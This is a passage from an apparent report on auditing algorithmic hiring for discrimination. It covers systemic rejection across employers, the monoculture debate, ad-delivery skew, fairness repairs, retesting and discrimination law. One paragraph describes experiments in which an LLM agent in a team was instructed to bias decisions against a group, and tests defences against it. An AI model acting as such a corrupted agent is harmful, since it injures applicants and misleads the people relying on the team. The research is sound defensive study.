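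The vendor's records also show what happened to people who applied to several employers. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) explains why outcomes across employers need to be measured separately. Suppose three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two of them. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If no candidate is rejected more than once, everyone gets at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases, so no audit of a single company can distinguish them.

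Some people will meet systemic rejection by chance. An auditor therefore calculates how many such people there would be if employers' decisions about each person were statistically independent. When employers have different pass rates, the number of acceptances a person receives then follows a Poisson-binomial distribution. The chance of receiving none is the product of the employers' rejection rates.

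Suppose 100 people each apply to three employers that reject 50%, 40% and 30% of them. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all three reject a person is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. The chance that only the first employer accepts is 0.06, only the second 0.09 and only the third 0.14, so the chance of exactly one acceptance is 0.29. The last column shows an invented result for comparison.

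| Acceptances | People expected if decisions are independent | People observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 29 | 20 |
| 2 | 44 | 26 |
| 3 | 21 | 36 |

Both columns contain 180 acceptances, and each employer accepts the same number of people in both, but three times as many people as expected receive no acceptances. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced this ratio of observed to expected as a measure of what they call outcome homogenization. If applicants choose different positions, the auditor calculates the product for each person and takes the average.

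In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who made four applications and 4% of those who made ten got no recommendation. If every position had rejected the average 41.8% of its applicants and the decisions had been independent, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' baseline instead uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed figure was significantly higher than this baseline whatever the number of applications.

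The 4% figure is imprecise because only 522 people made exactly ten applications. About 21 of them got no recommendation, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2.5% to 6%. The evidence is much stronger for small numbers of applications, since 368,192 people made two and 101,518 made three. 84% of applicants made only one, so the data don't show how they would have fared elsewhere.

Part of the excess follows mechanically from shared models and reused game results. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company. An applicant scored twice by the same model got the same score, but this happened to few applicants. More often, different models scored the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days. A poor result therefore counted in every application the person made to a pymetrics client during that time.

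### How much of it the vendor causes

For comparison, the researchers used a study in which economists sent about 83,000 invented job applications to 108 large US companies. The researchers treated applications with the same name and personal characteristics as one applicant, then counted how many applicants were contacted by no company.

| Applications | Expected to have no reply if independent | Observed |
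|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |

Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.69). The raw rate after ten applications, 3.2%, is close to the 4% in the pymetrics data, although the 108 companies were much more selective and contacted only about a quarter of applicants. Comparing raw rates from two markets therefore requires a baseline for each.

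The researchers suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by one central vendor. I put less weight on this comparison than they do, because the economists designed their CVs to be equally appealing.

The companies had little reason to agree about which applicants were strong, whereas real applicants differ in how qualified they are. Suppose ten employers decide independently, and each rejects every applicant in the more qualified half with probability 0.2 and every applicant in the less qualified half with probability 0.6. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline for the share of people who get ten rejections would be 0.01%. The true figure is 0.30%, nearly 30 times as high, even though the employers share no algorithm.

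*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* acknowledges that it has no independent measure of applicants' quality, so it remains unclear how much of the well-established excess of systemic rejection is due to the vendor. Toups and colleagues defend the independence baseline by arguing that any correction for difficult cases must first decide for whom they are difficult. To isolate the vendor's effect, an auditor can calculate the baseline separately for groups of similarly qualified applicants, or have a second vendor score the same applicants.

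Researchers can also use a vendor's models to find out how rejected applicants would have fared elsewhere, which hiring records don't show. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through its models, which produced results for 939 people on 495 models. Every one of these people was recommended by at least 52 models.

Because nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, a narrower analysis gave each person only the models that shared at least one applicant with the models the person had really faced. This still raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. With applications drawn at random from these sets, it took 25 applications to bring systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Getting a job would take more applications, since a recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter.

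### Whether one group bears more of it

The study reports adverse impact by race, but it reports systemic rejection only for all applicants together, so the 4% is not evidence of racial discrimination. The gaps at individual positions don't establish whether systemic rejection differs by race, because they measure how often each model rejects members of a group, not how often the models reject the same members.

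If Black applicants made up 3.6% of people with ten applications, as they do of the whole set, there would be about 19 of them, far too few for a breakdown by race. At the same share, there would be about 13,000 among people with two applications, which is plenty.

Each group needs its own baseline. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of group X and 40% of group Y. If their decisions were independent, 6.4% of each group would face systemic rejection, but the auditor finds 6.4% in X and 16% in Y. This is emergent disparity in the strict sense, since every employer has an impact ratio of 1.00. The impact ratio for getting at least one acceptance is 84% divided by 93.6%, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule even though people in Y are two and a half times as likely to be rejected by all three employers. The auditor should therefore compare the groups on both acceptance by at least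 one employer and rejection by all of them, and report both results.

Toups and colleagues found a difference of this kind in medical imaging when they compared prominent dermatology models with board-certified dermatologists on the same photographs. The models were more likely to be all right or all wrong when the skin was darker, while the dermatologists' agreement did not vary with skin tone. Earlier tests had shown that both models and doctors were less accurate on darker skin, but testing one model at a time could not have shown this second disparity.

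Privacy rules may prevent an auditor from matching one person's records across employers. Bommasani and colleagues offer a version of their measure that needs only each group's rejection rate at each employer. If two employers both reject 40% of X and 60% of Y, multiplying each group's two rates gives 0.16 for X and 0.36 for Y. With groups of equal size, the average is 0.26, barely above the 0.25 obtained by multiplying the employers' overall rejection rates of 50%. Using only the worse-off group gives 0.36/0.25 = 1.44, which shows the disparity more clearly. Neither version would detect the emergent disparity in the previous example, because X and Y had identical rejection rates there.

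### Where the worry about monoculture came from

The first formal model concerned harm to employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. They proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, using the algorithm can be the best choice for each firm even though the firms hire worse people on average than if neither had used it.

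To see why, suppose a large pool contains one outstanding candidate. A firm's own ranking puts this person first 60% of the time. The shared algorithm puts them first 70% of the time and second 10% of the time.

| | First firm hires the outstanding candidate | Second firm does | Either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own rankings | 60% | 24% | 84% |
| Both use the algorithm | 70% | 10% | 80% |

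If the first firm misses the outstanding candidate, a second firm with its own ranking judges the remaining candidates independently, while one using the same algorithm just takes the next candidate on the same list. Yet neither firm gains by giving up the algorithm while the other keeps it. If one did, its chance of hiring the outstanding candidate would fall from 40% to 39%, averaged over going first and going second.

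Later work suggests that such losses are limited. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that hiring can improve drastically when firms consider that their rivals use the same scores, instead of all interviewing the top scorers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. Both results concern the total quality of hires and don't show which applicants are left without a job.

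Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, shifted attention to the people an algorithm rejects. They argue that one employer with a silly rule, such as interviewing only people in purple shoelaces, does not wrong the people it turns away. The moral problem begins when the same rule governs a large part of the market. Suppose the few graduates of one college in a vendor's training data all happened to be poor employees. Every client of that vendor might then reject the college's graduates, who would have nowhere else to apply. The algorithm could still pass any standard test of group fairness, because these graduates need not belong to any protected group.

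Having several vendors may not help if they build their tools from the same training data or underlying model. Bommasani and colleagues tested this on three fairness datasets and found that models with shared training data failed the same people more often. The results were mixed for models adapted from one large general-purpose model, and depended heavily on the method of adaptation.

Toups and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial products from different companies. On recordings of spoken digits, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of cases. If these failures were independent, all three systems would have failed together on 2.7% of cases, but they did so on 12.9%. Of the errors a company could have fixed from one year to the next, 27% were on cases that both competitors also got wrong, but only 10% of the improvements were on such cases. An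 auditor therefore can't expect systemic failure to fade as each vendor improves.

### The case that monoculture excludes no more people

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject most of this worry. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model. Their main argument is that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the employers share one algorithm or use 90 different ones. Rejection by one employer also doesn't imply rejection by all, because when two employers use the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. Using a variety of algorithms gets more people hired only if employers hire everyone above a fixed score, and in that case the variety also increases the number of jobs.

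They accept that a shared algorithm and a mixture of algorithms will exclude different people, but deny that a shared one is generally more likely to exclude a whole social group. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a single shared one is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, only a mixture can exclude a whole group. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice. B gets no job despite coming second on both lists. If B is the only applicant from a minority, the market has excluded that minority although neither firm ranked it last.

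Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because the outcome follows directly from one ranking. With many algorithms, the outcome also depends on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. The pymetrics study partly supports this argument, since researchers could simulate 939 people's prospects only because one company held all the models. But the study also shows that a single vendor can have many algorithms, which limits the argument. Pymetrics had 555 models, and their pooled results looked acceptable.

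The arithmetic is hard to dispute for jobs, but it requires a fixed number of places. It doesn't apply to speech recognition, for example, where someone whose speech no product recognises loses out and no one else gains. Hedden and Raghavan also assume that everyone applies everywhere and that firms fill every vacancy from a full ranking. Neither assumption held for the pymetrics models, because most applicants encountered only one or two of the models, which sorted people into two classes instead of ranking them.

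### Whether employers should randomise

To address exclusion, Creel proposes that individual firms add randomness to their screening. According to Hedden and Raghavan's discussion of an unpublished manuscript, Creel argues that people rejected by every algorithm could reasonably object to the arrangement if a cheap alternative would leave fewer people in their position, rather than just putting someone else there.

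Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, work out how such a lottery could operate. They start from the philosopher John Broome's view that people with stronger claims to something scarce deserve a better chance of getting it, but people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance. They add that a score is only an estimate, so a firm that always takes the top scorers treats small and uncertain differences as decisive.

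The partial lottery does not randomise the clearest cases. An employer with 1,000 applicants and 250 interviews would interview the top 125, then draw the other 125 from the next 250 people, with better odds for higher scores. In one simulation, this reduced the expected share of suitable people among those selected by about 2%. With more than two employers, it reduced systemic rejection by over 20%. On Swiss records of unemployed people, a similar lottery for places in support programmes lowered the share of places that went to the long-term unemployed by 0.8%. These results are simulated, and the size of the benefit depends on how many people have similar scores and how scarce the places are.

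The two sides disagree first about what an applicant loses. Creel argues that applicants have had a chance only if their score guarantees that a human will consider the application, so the number of people whose applications no human considers matters in itself. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job. A lottery for a fixed number of vacancies changes who is unemployed but not how many people are.

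They also disagree about whether fairness requires giving candidates with weaker claims some chance. Jain and colleagues follow Broome in thinking it does. Hedden and Raghavan find this far from obvious and think fairness may require giving the job to the best candidate. They argue that even if Broome is right, a definite decision can be closer to the ideal chances than a lottery. For example, if two people deserve chances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving the job to the first is a smaller error than tossing a coin.

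The pymetrics data can't settle this, because they stop at the recommendation. Following the same applicants to job offers would show whether people whom every model rejected stayed out of work longer than similar applicants, or soon found jobs with employers that used other methods. An audit should separately record how many people no recruiter considered and how many never got an offer. A lottery would also not help a group whose scores are too low because of bias, since its members would enter the draw with worse odds.

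### Competing advertisers

The 4.2 million applications came from people who already knew about the jobs. An advertising platform may have decided earlier who heard about them. Other advertisers' bids can skew an employer's audience even when every advertiser is fair by its own standard. The platform's predictions about which users will find an advertisement relevant can also skew it.

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) demonstrated both effects on Facebook. Delivery could be skewed even when advertisers chose very inclusive audiences, and the advertiser's budget and the ad's content each contributed significantly to the skew. Because these findings describe Facebook as it was in 2019, they give a reason to test a current system but don't show whether its delivery is skewed.

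If women are half of the intended audience but only 40% of the people who saw a job advertisement, the employer can't tell from its own figures whether it lost auctions for women to other advertisers or the platform predicted that women would be less interested. An auditor can help separate these causes by running a pair of advertisements at the same time, with the same audience, budget and bidding settings, so that both face the same competitors. The two jobs should have the same requirements, since otherwise a difference in delivery might reflect who is qualified.

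Suppose the auditor advertises two warehouse jobs that differ only in the goods handled, one with a tool company and one with a cosmetics company. Each advertisement gets 1,000 views from an audience that is half women.

| | Views by women | Views by men |
|---|---|---|
| Tool company | 350 | 650 |
| Cosmetics company | 450 | 550 |

Other advertisers' bids were the same for both ads, so the difference of 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 14) must come from how the platform treated the content, including anything it learned from early viewers' clicks. The auditor should repeat the test with several pairs of jobs, since the ads in one pair could differ in some detail of wording or picture.

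Both advertisements also reached fewer women than men. Competition could explain this, but so could a prediction that women are less interested in warehouse work of any kind, or men spending more time on the platform than women. The auditor can test for competition by running one advertisement at several budgets with everything else unchanged. If the share of women rises with the budget, the employer was probably losing auctions for them at the lower budgets.

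The two causes call for different action. An employer who bids more can sometimes reduce a skew that emerges from competition, but a skew from the platform's predictions comes from one component, which only the platform can change.

Neither kind appears in a screening vendor's records. Suppose an advertisement reaches 6% of the qualified men in a city and 4% of the qualified women, and men and women who see it apply at the same rate. The vendor's model recommends female applicants at 0.85 times the rate of male applicants. The vendor would correctly report an impact ratio of 0.85 among applicants, but the ratio among all qualified people in the city would be 0.57.

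## Repairing the system and testing it again

Finding and correcting the component with a gap can't repair the system of two hiring agents, because neither agent has one. When two components have gaps that offset each other, correcting only one can make the outcome worse. In Bower and colleagues' example of a two-stage hiring process where the gaps cancel out, making only the interview stage even-handed would cut the expected number of minority hires from 0.2 to 0.07.

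A later stage can also undo a correction even if it is unbiased. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* examines companies whose screening algorithm must shortlist equal numbers of men and women. Suppose 700 men and 300 women of equal ability apply, the algorithm shortlists the best 50 of each, and a manager hires the ten best people on the shortlist. If the manager ranks people exactly as the algorithm does, the ten hires are the ten best of all 1,000 applicants, on average seven men and three women, just as they would be without the balanced shortlist. If the two rankings are unrelated, the manager hires five of each on average.

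In simulations based on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms, balanced shortlists sometimes had a negligible effect on hiring. The effect depended mainly on how closely the algorithm and the manager agreed. The study's remedy is an algorithm that picks candidates the manager would probably overlook but who are still competitive by the manager's criteria. This raised the share of women among hires without a substantial loss of quality. Because the simulations used past applications, they don't show how managers would react to such a shortlist.

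### Sharing one advertising slot

Dwork and Ilvento offer a repair for competing advertisers called RandomizeThenClassify:

1. The platform gives each advertiser a fixed probability, the same for every visitor.
2. For each visitor, it draws one advertiser using those probabilities.
3. Only that advertiser decides whether to show its ad. If it declines, the slot stays empty.

In the earlier example, the job advertiser bids on two equally qualified people with probability 0.6, while the household-goods advertiser, which wins ties, bids on them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. If the platform instead picks one of the two advertisers at random with equal probability, both people see the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the gap of 0.24 disappears. The guarantee holds for any number of advertisers, without coordination between them, provided each is individually fair for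 its own task.

The slot has to stay empty when the chosen advertiser declines. If the platform offered it to the other advertiser, the probabilities would be 0.45 and 0.57, the same as when it settles ties by tossing a coin.

Empty slots are the main cost. The table counts advertisements shown to 1,000 people like the first and 1,000 like the second.

| Method | Chance of seeing the job ad | Job ads shown | Household ads shown | Total |
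|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household goods always wins | 0.30 and 0.54 | 840 | 600 | 1,440 |
| RandomizeThenClassify | 0.30 and 0.30 | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Job advertiser skips some people | 0.30 and 0.30 | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |

RandomizeThenClassify loses 540 placements, or 37.5%. Advertisers can recover some of them by bidding on more people, since they no longer need to outbid anyone.

The last row shows another method from Dwork and Ilvento, which loses only 240. The household-goods advertiser still leaves the slot free half the time for the first person and 90% of the time for the second. To compensate, the job advertiser considers the second person in a random five-ninths of the cases where the slot is free, which gives both people the same chance of seeing the job ad.

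This method requires the job advertiser to know how often its competitor leaves each person's slot free, and it can create a disparity when that changes. Suppose the household-goods advertiser starts bidding on both people with probability 0.3. Their chances of seeing the job advertisement would be equal without any correction, but with the old correction they are 0.42 and 0.23. The method also can't help mothers if the household-goods advertiser outbids the job advertiser for every one of them, because no free slots remain to share out, whereas RandomizeThenClassify would still reach them.

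### Filling a fixed number of places

An employer with 100 applicants and 20 places can use Dwork and Ilvento's PermuteThenClassify:

1. Put all the applicants in random order.
2. Go down the list and let an individually fair classifier accept or reject each person.
3. Stop once it has accepted 20.
4. If the number of people left on the list ever equals the number of places left, accept them all.

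Any two people's chances of a place then differ by no more than their chances of being accepted by the classifier. This works best when the classifier's acceptance rate suits the number of places. If it accepts 5% of people, about 16 of the 20 places go to whoever the shuffle put last. If it accepts 80%, the places fill after about 25 people and the rest are never considered.

To reduce such arbitrary choices, they also propose WeightedSampling, which lists every possible group of 20 and picks one with probability proportional to the sum of its members' acceptance probabilities. This is close to random selection, although they expect it to choose better people. It gives the same probabilities as choosing one person in proportion to acceptance probability and the other 19 at random. If the classifier is certain to accept five of 100 applicants and reject the rest, PermuteThenClassify selects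 all five, while WeightedSampling gives each of them only a 35% chance.

If people arrive one at a time, the employer can still use PermuteThenClassify as long as they come in random order and it knows how many to expect. If it knows the number but someone else controls the order, it can pick 20 positions in the queue at random beforehand, which is fair but ignores ability. If it doesn't know the number and someone else controls the order, no method is fair. The practical solution is to set a closing date and then shuffle the applications.

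### Repairing a chain of decisions

The employer with two hiring agents could send each applicant to only one of them, chosen by coin toss. Each agent passes half of each group, so 500 people pass from X and 500 from Y. If the company has room for only 550 interviews, a lottery among those 1,000 gives each group about 275.

The drawback is that nobody has passed both checks. About 220 of the 275 people from X would also have passed the other agent, but only about 83 of those from Y. If the recruiter later applies the criterion that each applicant wasn't checked against, the impact ratio drops back to 0.375. This repair therefore lasts only if the employer can do without one of the criteria. If unbroken careers don't predict good work, dropping agent A is simpler.

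#### Making each stage fair to those who reach it

An employer that needs both checks can require every stage to select the same share of each group that reaches it. Emelianov and colleagues proved that the final result is then fair too. Agent A had passed 500 people from X and 500 from Y, so Agent B would have to pass the same number from each group, even though it already treats the groups equally on the full pool.

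They calculated the most precise selection rules for two-stage processes built from three standard datasets, assuming that the decision-maker knows exactly how characteristics and suitability are distributed among applicants. A process that had to be fair only at the end was up to 1.6 times as precise as one that had to be fair at every stage. In that worst case, requiring fairness at every stage would cut the share of suitable people among those selected from, say, 80% to 50%. But requiring fairness only at the end allowed gaps of up to 60 percentage points at the first stage, which matters if being rejected there is itself harmful.

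Requiring fairness at every stage usually reduced precision only slightly when the first stage had access to group membership. When it didn't, a process that had to be fair only at the end tended to be nearly fair at the first stage too. But in some cases where only the second stage had access to group membership, both the loss of precision and the first-stage gap were large.

For the recommender systems in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, making every model fair separately was largely enough.

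#### Changing who moves on

Some employers can't redesign their tests. In *Multi Stage Screening*, Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) keep the tests and their order fixed and change only the probability that someone moves on after passing or failing, aiming for equal opportunity to reach the final interview.

In their example, a test passes every qualified person in one group and 80% of those in the other, along with half of the unqualified people in each. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 400 of them qualified:

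| Who gets an interview | Qualified from X | Qualified from Y | Unqualified | Share of interviewees who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passes | 400 | 320 | 600 | 55% |
| 80% of X's passes, all of Y's | 320 | 320 | 540 | 54% |
| X's passes, everyone from Y | 400 | 400 | 900 | 47% |

The rule in the second row hardly affects precision but turns away 80 qualified people from X. The rule in the third row keeps every qualified person but adds 300 unproductive interviews. Both rules treat people differently by group. Blum and colleagues found that a rule that ignores group membership can be much worse and sometimes has to bypass all the tests.

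Their method can repair compounded gaps but not emergent ones. It assumes that a person's chance of passing a test depends only on group and qualification, and that qualified people are more likely to pass. Under those assumptions, people who pass one test are never less likely than the rest of their group to pass another. In group Y, however, the hiring agents tend to pass different people. Before relying on the method, an auditor should check for this by comparing each test's pass rate among all qualified people with its rate among those who passed the earlier tests.

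Another possibility is to test some people more. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2020), in *Efficient Candidate Screening Under Multiple Tests and Implications for Fairness*, showed that when tests are noisier for one group, an employer can't get the same outcomes for both groups by giving them the same number of tests and applying the same rule. Extra tests for the noisier group can equalise the error rates. For example, if a test is right 90% of the time for X and 80% for Y, the majority result of three independent tests for Y is right 89.6% of the time. The burden falls partly on people from Y, who have to take three tests while people from X take one.

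#### Selecting teams that later stages will compare

When a later stage compares people within a team, the employer can choose the team in a way that stays fair under many of the scoring rules that stage might use. Dwork and colleagues require the employer to declare in advance how those rules may behave. For example, it might declare that if a similar person replaced someone in a team, they would get a similar score. The employer must then be just as likely to pick a given team with one person as with an equally good substitute, a condition that PermuteThenClassify meets.

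The company can later change its bonus or promotion policy, within the declared limits, without redesigning its hiring. But it can't choose the policy after seeing the team, for example by switching to equal bonuses because it dislikes the person who would have earned the largest.

This guarantee covers people's chances before hiring. To make the chances fair among people already hired, the employer can toss a weighted coin for each applicant. If too few applicants succeed, the employer starts again. Otherwise, the employer fills the team at random from those who succeeded.

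Both methods reduce the company's control over the team's make-up. The company could no longer ensure that every team has a designer, or always place minority recruits beside a more experienced colleague who then wins the promotion. It could still appoint mentors who aren't competing for the same promotion. Another version allows a planned mix of ability levels, but only if later rules consider only how many people a team has at each level. For some kinds of later rule, no fair selection method exists.

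### Repairing a team of agents

In the lending example, replacing discussion with a majority vote would reduce the gap from 12 points to 4.8. Asking agents for independent answers before they talk is a weaker repair. The agents that Nguyen and colleagues tested all answered independently first, and new stereotypes still appeared once they read one another's answers. The first answers protect applicants only if they affect the decision, for example through a vote or a rule that a person reviews every case where discussion reverses the initial majority.

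In the same experiments, removing some of the links between agents helped even when the team didn't become a chain. With Llama 3.1 70B, removing 40% of the links cut the share of conversations that ended with a stereotyped answer from 29.3% to 19.2%, about three-quarters of the improvement from using a chain.

Changing the model can have a larger effect, but in either direction. The table gives the share of conversations free of stereotypes when four cooperating agents represented the groups in the question:

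| Model | BBQ benchmark | StereoSet benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8% | 66.0% |

A company that chose its model by one benchmark would do badly on the other, so it should compare models on its own cases. Each of these teams used a single model, so the results don't show whether mixing models helps.

The company has to hide group markers from the first agent onward, because in *Disparity Laundering* removing them just before the final step was too late. Even complete removal leaves clues to group membership, such as career breaks and addresses. The auditor still needs the group data, so the company should keep it in a separate file that the agents can't read.

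Nguyen and colleagues also instructed one agent to favour or disadvantage a group, then tested four existing defences against this planted bias. Two were warnings in the prompts, one telling agents to be cautious and the other telling them to counteract suspicious messages. The other two gave agents a false memory of having refused or reported such a message. Most defences helped somewhat, but results varied widely between models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of conversations free of bias stayed between 3% and 6%. The published chart rescales these figures to between 40% and 50%, so a reader who missed the note about rescaling would think the defences worked far better than they did.

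Adding neutral agents worked best. That makes sense when the bias comes from one corrupted agent, because the others can outnumber it. This approach offers less protection when every agent runs on the same model and shares its bias.

### When to test again

A full retest runs every component alone and then the whole system, on the same people. The employer should do one before launching any repair, and again after most changes:

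| Change | What it can alter | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or threshold | Which people a component passes, even if its pass rates stay the same | Everything |
| New vendor | Gaps that the old component cancelled | Everything, including rejection across employers if the vendor serves several |
| Different order | Any component that reads earlier results or compares the remaining candidates | Everything, unless each component judges people separately and ignores the others' results |
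| Different applicants | How often components agree about each group, and any correction tuned to past applicants | Everything, on a new reference population |

The exception for order applies to the two hiring agents, where only the stage ratios need recalculating.

A change in who applies is easy to overlook because the software has not changed. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) warns that a model can satisfy its fairness constraints in training and still be significantly unfair to future candidates, because the training data cover only people who were hired.

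Between retests, the company should track these figures for each group:

- the share of people who get the system outcome, including subgroups that a repair could harm, such as mothers;
- the share of applicants, compared with the reference population;
- how often two components agree, which requires sending a small random sample of rejected applicants on to the later components;
- how often staff override a decision, or discussion reverses a vote;
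- how many people drop out between stages.

An unusual figure should trigger a retest rather than an automatic shutdown, because twelve independent monthly checks at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The plan should say in advance what result stops deployment. If the company has set its tolerance at an impact ratio of 0.8, it can use the 95% confidence interval:

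| Selected from X and Y | Impact ratio | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 150 of 1,000 each | 0.375 | 0.32–0.44 | Stop |
| 200 and 150 of 2,000 each | 0.75 | 0.61–0.92 | Don't launch; test more people |
| 275 and 275 of 1,000 each | 1.00 | 0.87–1.15 | Go ahead if the other checks pass |

If a system already in use falls in the middle row, the company should limit its use and set a date for a larger test. Whatever the ratio, the company should stop deployment if a repair closed the main gap by shutting out a subgroup, as when the employer raised its bids for women and still reached no mothers. It should also stop deployment if the records don't show which versions of the components made the decisions, because the auditor then can't tell what the test covered.

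Stopping a component also changes the system. If recruiters take over from agent B, their decisions may combine with agent A's to produce a new gap. The company should therefore name the fallback in the plan and test it before it is needed.

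## What discrimination and AI law requires to be tested

Most discrimination law doesn't require anyone to test a decision system before using it. An employer is liable if its decisions produce an unjustified gap, but someone else must first find the gap and prove what caused it. Newer AI laws do require tests, usually of one tool at a time. The last column of the table shows how each law would treat the two hiring agents. Each agent passes half of each group, but together they give interviews to 40% of X and 15% of Y.

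| Law | Unit it examines | Who must test | Treatment of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | A particular employment practice, or the whole process if nobody can separate its elements | Nobody in advance; the claimant in court | Depends on which practice the claimant challenges |
| Uniform Guidelines (US) | The total selection process for a job, then its components | The employer | The first check finds the gap, but the component checks may not |
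| Local Law 144 (New York City) | One automated tool | An independent auditor, every year | Depends on whose results the auditor uses |
| California and Illinois employment rules | The employer's use of automated systems | Nobody | Could cover the combined effect |
| Equality directives (EU) | A provision, criterion or practice | Nobody in advance; the claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination | Could cover the rule that joins the agents |
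| AI Act (EU, from December 2027) | One AI system and its intended purpose | The provider, while the user monitors | Tests before sale can miss the gap; later monitoring could find it |

### Naming the practice that caused the gap

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits US employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under *§ 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, a disparate-impact claim has up to three steps. The claimant must first show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

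In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required workers alleging discrimination to identify the specific hiring practices responsible for a racial disparity. Most of the unskilled cannery workers at the Alaskan salmon canneries in the case were nonwhite, while most workers in the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more, were white. The cannery workers relied on that contrast, but the Court feared that if it were enough, employers would adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued.

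Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, describes the act as nullifying *Wards Cove*, but Congress kept the requirement to show that each challenged practice causes a disparate impact. It added an exception that allows a court to analyse the whole decision process as one practice if the claimant can show that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis".

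An applicant from group Y could describe the practice in three ways:

| Practice challenged | Evidence of a gap | Employer's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Agent B, as the company uses it | B passes 80% of X and 30% of Y | B passes half of each group when it sees everyone |
| The rule that applicants must pass both agents | 40% of X and 15% of Y get interviews | The rule has no effect apart from the agents' decisions |
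| The whole process, under the exception | 40% of X and 15% of Y get interviews | The company can run each agent separately |

Challenging agent B is the simplest approach. The statute concerns a practice that the employer "uses", which supports measuring B on the people it judges. But this works only because B runs second. If the company ran both agents on all 2,000 applicants and interviewed those who passed both, neither agent's records would show a gap.

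The statute also excuses an employer from showing that a specific practice is necessary if it demonstrates that the practice does not cause the disparate impact. To demonstrate this, the employer could cite each agent's equal pass rates on the full pool. If a court accepted this for both agents, the employer would never have to justify a gap of 25 percentage points. The claimant could respond with the lottery test, in which replacing either agent removes the entire gap.

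A thorough audit can weaken the case for the exception, because an auditor who runs each agent alone has literally separated them. The claimant could reply that analyzing the agents separately fails here, since they produce the gap only together. It is unclear which argument a court would accept.

The official legislative history of the 1991 act, a short memorandum, gives the claimant some support. Under it, courts may treat "functionally-integrated" parts of one criterion or test as a single practice, such as the minimum height and weight requirements for Alabama prison guards in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). The employer could object that height and weight were both proxies for strength, while agent A judges careers and agent B judges technical skill. A team of agents that discuss each applicant and return one answer fits the exception better.

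### When the total looks fair

A company can't defend an unfair stage by pointing to a fair final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court reviewed a written exam that candidates had to pass before Connecticut would consider them for permanent jobs as welfare supervisors. The percentages in the table come from a Cato Institute article.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black candidates' rate divided by white candidates' |
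|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the examination | 54% | 80% | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

Among those who passed, the department promoted about 42% of the Black candidates and 17% of the white ones. This more than offset the examination's effect on the overall promotion rate for Black candidates, but it did not help those who had failed. Title VII protects "any individual" from losing employment opportunities, so the Court allowed the candidates who had failed to challenge the examination.

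An auditor therefore has a legal reason to test components even when the system's overall outcomes show no gap. *Teal* concerned a pass-fail barrier, so it applies most clearly to an agent that removes people from the process, and less clearly to one whose low score another agent can offset.

### The Uniform Guidelines

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Federal Register (1978) records a dispute, later decided in *Teal*, over whether a selection process can break the law because of one component when the process as a whole has no adverse impact. One side argued that it cannot, while employee representatives objected that the law protects individuals.

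The agencies settled on the "bottom line" rule, under which they would usually examine components only if the total process had an adverse impact. The EEOC listed two exceptions. One covers procedures that continue patterns of job assignment caused by earlier discrimination. The other covers requirements that courts or agencies have generally found unrelated to similar jobs, such as a minimum height or having no arrest record. The rule describes how the agencies use their discretion, so private claimants can still rely on *Teal*.

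Under the Guidelines, the unit to be tested is the total selection process "for a job". A single ratio pooled across all of a vendor's clients, like the pymetrics figure, therefore doesn't measure what the Guidelines require.

Several other provisions affect how an audit should work:

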